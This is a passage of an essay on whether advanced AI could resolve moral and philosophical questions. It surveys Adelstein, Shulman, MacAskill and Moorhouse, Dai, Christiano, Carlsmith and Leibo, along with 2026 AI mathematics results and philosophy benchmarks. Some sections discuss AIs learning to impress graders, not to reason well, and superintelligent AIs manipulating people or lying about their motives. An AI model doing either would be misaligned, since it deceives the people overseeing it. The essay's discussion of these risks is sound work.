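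The first of Adelstein's two main methods is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions, and developers modify the AIs to score higher. Once the AIs are somewhat better at philosophy than their graders, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The method assumes that graders at every stage can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This is plausible for humans, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was a very good moral philosopher than to write like him.

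Adelstein accepts that the assumption could fail at a higher level. It could also hold at every level without producing agreement, if an ideal Kantian turned out to be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian. Small grading errors could also accumulate. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of rewarding better reasoning and a 5% chance of rewarding reasoning that merely impresses the graders. If later rounds cannot undo a mistake, the chance of getting through twenty rounds without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In a podcast with Adelstein for the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre.

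Adelstein credits the other method, which he considers arguably the most promising, to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might put more weight on intuitions, another on simplicity, and they might differ over whether to trust judgements about particular cases or about general principles. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performer the questions whose answers nobody can check.

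Shulman's plan avoids relying on philosophers as judges, but it assumes that the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. Dai doubted this when he said that philosophy's past successes were mostly on problems with checkable solutions. Adelstein concedes that ethics might depend on having the right starting intuitions, which success in physics would not reveal. Two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is good to create happy people, and the test would then give no reason to prefer either. Adelstein replies that a superintelligence should at least lack familiar human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it, and that one could combine the views of several of the best AIs. Removing known biases would help, but it would settle a dispute only if one side's view rested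 on such a bias.

### When agreement between AIs is evidence

Adelstein would also compare different AIs' answers and trust them where they agree, since AIs that track the truth should reach the same answers. But AIs that have learned the same mistakes should agree too, so agreement is strong evidence only if it is much more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. That depends on how independent the AIs are.

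Today's models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. Adelstein counts this in their favour and expects future AIs to pick up many human intuitions in the same way, including that pointless, intense pain is bad. Such training may give an AI sensible values, but it also makes the AI's agreement with humans, or with another AI trained this way, weaker evidence that the shared view is correct. The jury theorem that Smith uses assumes independent voters. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of 101 models would reduce error only about as much as averaging two independent ones, since 101/(1 + 100 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

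*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) provides some evidence of how closely models can reproduce human opinion. The researchers had a language model simulate populations of physicists and philosophers of science, giving it little more than each person's field and career stage, and compared the answers with those of real people on 30 philosophical statements. The average gap was 8.4% for physicists and 8.9% for philosophers of science. A simulated population that matches a divided profession will also be divided. This design can show that a model has absorbed a profession's distribution of opinion, but not which opinions are correct or what the model would conclude if it reasoned for itself.

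Computer-checked mathematics is an example of better independence. Joachim Breitner, who wrote a program for checking proofs, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users should run a proof through several checkers because a bug in one is hopefully absent from the others. Different people write the checkers, sometimes in different programming languages. The nearest equivalent in philosophy would be AIs with different training data and epistemic constitutions. Their agreement would be much better evidence than agreement among near copies, especially if some of them began with values that few humans hold. It would still be hard to rule out a shared assumption that none of their designers had noticed.

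### The case against convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that we shouldn't expect most people with power to reach the correct moral view and act on it, even in good conditions for reflection. They accept that advanced AI would help. It could settle factual disputes and point out errors that people would admit once they saw them, and each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. But they doubt that this reflection would lead everyone to the same moral views.

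MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's agreement is a poor guide to whether more capable reasoners would agree, because most of it concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters will both want to cure diseases. Given enough technology, the first might aim for beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, and the second would find little value in that. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. The comparison works if reflection is partly a random walk, but if good arguments lead everyone towards the same conclusions, more reflection would bring people closer together.

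Moral realists believe that there are moral truths, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that convergence is more likely if realism is correct. But they worry that the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what morality requires, as some already avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. If it doesn't, they may find out and carry on as before. The second possibility is a problem for CEV, in which an AI acts on what extrapolated people want. If they all came to believe the same moral truth but none of them wanted to act on it, the AI would ignore it.

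The argument is different if there are no moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. MacAskill (2025), in the same series, *Better Futures*, suggests that an anti-realist can replace the "correct" view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Different people would then converge only if their processes led to the same preferences. People usually become anti-realists because they distrust claims of objective correctness, so they are unlikely to accept that a single idealisation procedure is objectively right for everyone. If each person reflects in the way she now endorses, MacAskill and Moorhouse see too many "free parameters", or choices that neither facts nor logic settle, to expect convergence.

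Some of these choices are about values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People also have to make choices about the procedure itself, including how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences, how much weight to give intuitions relative to simplicity, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

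Population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, shows how much one such choice can matter. The total view adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view first subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each life, so that an extra life improves the world only if it is good enough. Suppose the same resources could support either a million lives that are barely good, with a welfare of 1 each, or a hundred excellent lives with a welfare of 100 each. If the critical level is 5, the two views value these worlds as follows:

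| View | A million lives at welfare 1 | A hundred lives at welfare 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Critical-level | −4,000,000 | 9,500 |

On the total view, the small population achieves 1% of the value available, while on the critical-level view, the large one is worse than nothing. Adelstein describes nearly the same stakes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), with a loss of around 99% in one direction and a possibly bad world in the other. The two sides could agree on every fact, so more knowledge would not resolve their disagreement. Critical-level theorists can also disagree among themselves. In this example, those who set the level below about 0.99 would prefer the million lives, and those who set it higher would prefer the hundred. A realist can say that one of these levels is correct, but an anti-realist has to explain why everyone's reflection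 would settle on the same one.

Even Adelstein does not assume that more capable reasoners would agree. If there are no moral facts, he wants AIs to compromise between the theories that ideally reflective humans would reach. In his example, 50% of these humans end up with the total view, 20% with a critical-level view, and 30% with person-affecting views, on which what matters is how outcomes affect particular people. His optimism about AIs finding the right answers therefore depends largely on moral realism, which philosophers still dispute.

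The argument against convergence casts more doubt on complete agreement than on partial agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that a future can lose most of its possible value by going wrong on just one of many questions, so they are looking for agreement on nearly all of them. The cautious form of CEV needs much less agreement because it acts only where extrapolated wishes cohere. In the example above, both theories would reject a world of a million lives at welfare −10 at any positive critical level. Free parameters allow this kind of agreement, but not agreement on which future would be best.

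### What AI has shown so far

AI made remarkable progress in mathematics in 2026. According to a digest of press reports by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Alpöge released no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

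Mathematicians agreed within a day that the proof was correct. As the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Mathematicians could therefore accept the proof without understanding it or trusting Claude.

Deciding whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean still needs human judgement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could redefine the whole numbers in Lean and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but in philosophy this step is often most of the work. Some theorems in population ethics show that no theory can satisfy all of several conditions that seem obvious.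 An AI could prove many more such theorems, but people would still have to decide which condition to give up.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and other areas, collected to measure skill at this kind of question. Experts rated each critique on criteria such as how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target. The researchers then asked models to rate the same critiques. One position is that this argument derives an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry Madeline. One weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what she believes, and the moral claim enters with the premise that all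 her beliefs are true. Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

Most of the models' ratings were much better than that. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an average error of 0.208 against the main rater's first scores, compared with 0.139 for a second expert on the same critiques. The researchers conclude that top models were getting close to expert performance, and current models may well be closer, since those tested date from 2025. However, the critiques written by experts were almost always strong and had a recognisable style, so a model could rate them highly for that style without following the argument. Even a perfect score would show only that a model judged arguments as this small group of experts did.

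Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better with it and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, but most such differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over. If they are right, and this remains true of stronger models, it is a problem for Shulman's plan, which depends on such skills carrying over. It would also be a reason not to assume that an AI that improves rapidly at mathematics will improve as rapidly at ethics.

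*ArgBench* (2026) points to the same weakness in judging arguments. It combines 46 existing tasks, and across five families of models the hardest skill was assessing the quality of an argument, which is what each generation on Adelstein's ladder would have to do for the next. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning worked best for this skill. That need not conflict with the other study's result on extra thinking, since its models already explained their ratings in their ordinary answers. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories of law and can apply them to cases, but two models could both score highly and still disagree about which theory a judge should follow.

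The best support for the ladder comes from the human raters. Cooper and colleagues had at least four experts rate the same 52 critiques separately, then spend seven or eight hours discussing their differences. The experts were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. They resolved most of the large disagreements, and in one case people with opposite views of a conclusion largely agreed on how strong a critique of it was. So it seems possible to grade philosophical reasoning without first settling who is right, at least among colleagues with similar interests. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling a thought experiment was, which the raters had no further test to settle.

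## Can alignment proceed without philosophical agreement?

Dai's outside-view argument of 2013 assumed that the designers of a Friendly AI would have to settle many philosophical questions, at least implicitly, before switching it on. Christiano's main objection was that they might not have to settle questions such as those in metaethics or decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) first. They could build an AI that pursues what we would choose if we thought for longer, or one that leaves its owners in control and able to make further choices as they learn more.

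### Postponing the hard questions

Christiano argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so they are unlikely to all depend on the same seemingly impossible step unless someone can give a strong reason why they do. He asked Dai for an example of a philosophical problem that people must solve before human-level AI arrives. Dai said he couldn't give a single example because the problems depend on the design, but he expected every design to have some. One problem for Christiano's design was what "thought longer" and "remain in control" mean. An AI will inevitably influence people's options and choices, so people might make every decision themselves and still not be in control.

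Christiano replied that people don't need a formal definition of something to achieve it. This is clearly true in general, since parents raise honest children without a theory of honesty. He also pointed out that people need some way of reflecting even if they don't build AI, because anyone who goes on thinking and changing implicitly accepts one. Dai answered that without AI they would have much more time to get it right. Christiano thought the remaining question was mostly the empirical one of whether we would agree, after longer thought, that the AI had basically followed our wishes. Dai was not optimistic about hard-to-test empirical questions either, such as whether a program has security holes, which programmers often get wrong.

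Dai also worried that less careful people would outcompete careful ones. Someone who wants to fill the universe with simple blissful minds, or who mainly cares about the next few years, can use each new AI as soon as it works. Someone with complicated values has to check first that the AI will respect those values. Even if everyone kept what they already owned on Earth, most new wealth would go to those who did not wait. Dai concluded that only a "singleton", a single power able to block dangerous technology everywhere, could prevent this. Christiano agreed that a singleton would help but denied that it was the only way. This part of the dispute is about competition, and a solution to metaethics would not slow down anyone who ignored it.

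In a later exchange, Christiano argued that people should treat metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how one could tell that an answer is right, as a separate problem from controlling AI. He allowed that philosophical ignorance could be harmful in some cases, such as deciding how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed, but he tentatively guessed that philosophical errors would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", presumably a century's worth of thinking, however fast AI gets through it. He held more firmly that worries about metaphilosophy should not dampen his enthusiasm for work on control. Dai replied that he did not intend to dampen it, and that he knew of no other approach on which Christiano could spend his time more productively. This left a fairly narrow practical disagreement about how much people stand to lose if they learn to control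 AI long before they understand philosophy.

Human control over AI helps with philosophical questions only if the people in control want to reflect. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. People may choose AI advisers in the same way. Someone committed to a religion, or to putting the interests of biological humans above all else, might want an AI that reflects only within that commitment. That person would be in control in Christiano's sense, but any mistake in their starting beliefs would remain uncorrected.

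### "Human-like" philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also thinks that people can postpone most of philosophy, though he identifies a part that they can't. He wants AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and help civilisation handle later questions well, rather than an AI that people would trust to rule the universe, whose values would have to come out exactly right after unlimited reflection. He thinks people can build the AIs he wants without solving ethics or consciousness now, and without "meta-solving" them, which means being confident about what procedure would lead to the answers. People need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, which he says has always been their situation.

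Much of the worst behaviour is also easy to classify, since it takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. Carlsmith adds that a concept needs to withstand only as much pressure as the AI puts on it. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would drift towards borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we do not. An AI that behaves honestly without trying to be as honest as possible is less likely to push its concept of honesty to such extremes. Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable. People disagree about whether a fetus is a person, so some are presumably wrong about something important, but society continues to function. A mistake threatens the whole future only if it puts people permanently on the wrong path.

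Extending human concepts to new cases is the part of philosophy that cannot wait. Philosophers do this when they test a definition of knowledge against the stopped-clock case, or a theory of right action against the trolley problem, and adjust the theory or their intuitions until the two agree. AIs will have to do it constantly, because they will have far more information and ability than the people whose concepts they use.

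Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks it plausible that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, yet we have a poor understanding of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. A superintelligence could predict and control how people respond to what it says much better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer. When it chose how to present the facts, it would almost always be choosing what people end up believing. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulating anyone would therefore face dilemmas that no human has faced.

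Often the AI could not just ask people. There might be no time, or the case might be too complicated to explain, such as an interaction with a million bots through an intricate data structure. Asking can also raise the question at issue. Suppose the AI knows that people will approve of its plan if given one accurate description and object if given another. Before it can consult anyone, it has to decide which description is fair, which requires a view about manipulation. This is a concrete case of Dai's worry about the phrase "remain in control".

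Carlsmith calls the skill that AIs need here "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids "correct" because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. For example, different value systems give different verdicts on whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and even people who start from the same values might develop them in different ways. We may still care which way an AI follows, because one of them is ours, although we could not say exactly what our way is. If so, teaching an AI to do ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might arrive at similar methods.

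This avoids relying on moral realism, but it brings back the disagreement about procedures. Carlsmith accepts that different humans might endorse different kinds of philosophy even on reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to that of whom an AI is aligned to, and takes no strong position on either. That is reasonable for an AI with one user, but less satisfactory for manipulation, which involves at least two parties. If an AI negotiates on its user's behalf with a stranger who has a different idea of fair persuasion, following the user's idea may wrong the stranger.

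Alignment may not require exact agreement, though. Two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and Carlsmith thinks an AI with a somewhat alien concept of honesty could be too. But he says the concepts have to match more closely in borderline cases, which are also the cases where philosophy matters most.

Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, since a superintelligence would know how humans would extend their concepts. Getting it to use that knowledge is harder, and developers will find it difficult to check whether they have succeeded. They can grade a forecaster on last year's predictions and test a safety argument on a less dangerous system, but they never get this kind of feedback in ethics. At most they could observe that people had come to agree, and Carlsmith notes that this would not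 show that the people were right.

Carlsmith's plan is to build AIs that don't go rogue, use them for research that needs no delicate philosophical judgement, and then have them help with the cases that do. Policy on settling space might wait until then, but he admits that questions about manipulation probably can't, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. His argument reduces the amount of philosophy that people need at the start, but they still need to understand manipulation, a hard topic on which he thinks our understanding is underdeveloped.

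### Dai's case for metaphilosophy

In 2019 Dai restated his concern as an "argument from philosophical difficulty". A good long-term future seems to depend on correctly answering many very hard philosophical questions. If people can't answer all these questions before building advanced AI, the AI will need a way to answer them. Its designers could specify a method, but they would need to understand philosophical reasoning about as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. Or the AI could learn to do philosophy from people.

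Developers could specify a philosophical method for the AI or have it learn from people, but both options have problems. Nobody has a method to specify, and Dai defines philosophical problems as confusing questions that philosophers work on with methods they can apply but not explain. An AI that learns from people does not need the method explained, and this is roughly what Carlsmith has in mind. But, as with Adelstein's ladder, the AI could learn what impresses its teachers instead of what is right. It could also copy them faithfully on familiar questions and go wrong on new ones. Carlsmith can accept some of this because he wants AIs to reason as we would, while Dai asks whether we would reason well.

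In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asks why almost nobody else works on metaphilosophy, and describes four unnamed acquaintances. One expects that the first aligned AI will quickly make it possible to upload human minds, and can leave philosophical questions to the uploads. Another has an unpublished idea for making AIs good at philosophy but is too busy to write it up. A third keeps the subject in the back of their mind. The last thinks it important and neglected but is better suited to making AIs do what their users intend. Each position is sensible on its own, and the last is close to Christiano's. Together they show a weakness in treating control and metaphilosophy as separate problems, since dividing the labour works only if somebody takes up metaphilosophy.

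Dai's 2026 interview with Forethought discussed whether AIs' wisdom, meaning their philosophical and strategic competence, must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. There is some reason to expect a lag, because developers can check an AI's answers much more easily in mathematics than in philosophy. A lag would matter even if AIs eventually became excellent philosophers, because before then they might help people make irreversible decisions. But the lag may not be permanent, and an AI that can only do science might still give people more time by making the world safer.

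Critics of Dai's programme most often complain that nobody could act on it. A commenter on his 2023 post called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. They added that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation. There might also be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. If AI could kill everyone within a few years, regulation and technical safety are more urgent.

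Dai asked which philosophical questions this kind of practical experience would clarify, and who had succeeded that way before. The commenter mainly answered that it helps people become less confused and more capable in general, including about their own values. That may be true, but founding a company does not obviously help anyone decide whether it is good to create happy people. On urgency, Dai said he personally found surviving into a dystopia run by a narrowly aligned superintelligence a bit more frightening than everyone dying.

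Another participant replied that if there is no right way to do philosophy, the work is more urgent, because people cannount on smarter AIs to discover one and would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate. The commenter agreed that this was reasonable, but thought the best response was to improve global coordination and gain time. The participant's argument is probably the best one for starting soon, because it does not depend on moral realism. Capable AIs might correct our mistakes if realism is true, but if it is false, there may be no mistake for them to find, even if someone chose badly or by default.

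In another discussion, a critic accepted that some people should work on metaphilosophy but thought they should not aim to solve everything. The critic argued that philosophy and politics together might secure 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than 100%, and feared that people would use an unsolvable problem to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause in AI development. The reply was that narrowing the subject too early leads back to the strategies that metaphilosophy was supposed to question, and that a balanced research portfolio should have room for at least one full-time researcher. The criticism that the programme is too broad seems fair to Dai's description of it, since he says he is not making much progress alone, but it does not apply to every part. For example, someone could start on what counts as manipulation without first explaining what philosophy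 is.

### Living with disagreement

Dai has also suggested that a good future may need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone agrees on how to reflect on values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, that people need institutions more than agreement. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, they argue that much thinking about alignment, including CEV, rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all reach the same ethics. They propose to do without this axiom, much as mathematicians can drop Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry.

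Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?" The title of their paper comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt of many colours. On this view, conventions and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and parliaments hold the pieces together. People need not agree with a rule to follow it. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because the procedure was legitimate, or obey only because the state would enforce it. Leibo and colleagues want AI to work in a similar way, behaving in ways that suit its context. Communities could adapt it to their own norms, it would be revised continually, and authority over it would be spread across many centres instead of one. They worry that an AI with a single morality for everyone would provoke resistance and weaken the stability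 that careful AI development needs.

Leibo and colleagues describe well how divided societies survive, but their account is weaker as an argument against convergence. They point out that many disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. That evidence comes from humans, and defenders of extrapolation are talking about much better reasoners. Ideal reasoners also either would agree or would not, so we can't accept or reject convergence at will, like an axiom of geometry. Neither point undermines the practical proposal, because people have to live together in the meantime whether or not ideal reasoners would agree.

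Superintelligence would put these institutions under unusual strain. They work partly because people regard them as legitimate, and an AI that is good at persuasion could change what people regard as legitimate. Institutions also tend to serve those who can make demands on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that groups often won better treatment by protesting and striking, but that chickens can do neither, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. People could also design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, even if that servitude is wrong. If nobody with power happened to care about these animals or digital minds, a society could treat them terribly and still be peaceful.

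Besides keeping the peace, trade can give groups with different values more of what they want, because they often want different things. Suppose two groups each own half of every one of a million star systems, including ours. One wants as many flourishing lives as possible, wherever they are. The other wants only to preserve our solar system in its natural state. If each kept its half, each would get about 50% of what it wants. If the second group trades its share of the other 999,999 systems for the first group's share of ours, the first gets 99.9999% of what it wants and the second gets 100%, without either having to persuade the other of anything.

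The gains shrink when both groups want the same resources for incompatible uses. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with pleasure and the other with satisfied preferences. An equal split gives each group 50% of what it wants. If they could design beings whose lives were 70% as good as possible by both standards, filling the universe with those beings would be better for both groups, but splitting would be better if the best design reached only 30%. As technology improved, the two ideals would diverge and good hybrids would become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe choices where one option leads to a nearly ideal future on one view but rules one out on the other. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in their essay led him to raise his estimate to 5–10%, a large increase that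 still leaves out most of the possible value.

Threats can leave people worse off than having no dealings at all. Suppose each group has resources worth 50 to itself, and the second can spend 1 unit to create something that the first considers as bad as losing 40. The second group threatens to do so unless the first hands over 30 units. If the first group gives in, it keeps 20. If it refuses and the second carries out the threat, it is left with the equivalent of 10, so it does better to give in if it believes the threat. A firm policy of never giving in would remove the reason to threaten, but only if the second group learned of it before binding itself to act. Otherwise the first would end up with 10 and the second with 49, whereas each would have kept 50 if the threat had been impossible.

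A rule against threats would help, but someone would have to decide what counts as a threat. The hell-makers in Cederborg's example want hell for its own sake, so paying them not to create it looks like ordinary trade. If they had formed the plan in order to be paid, the same payment would look like extortion. But a group that could choose or redesign its own values could make itself sincerely want to carry out such a plan, and paying it not to would then look like trade.
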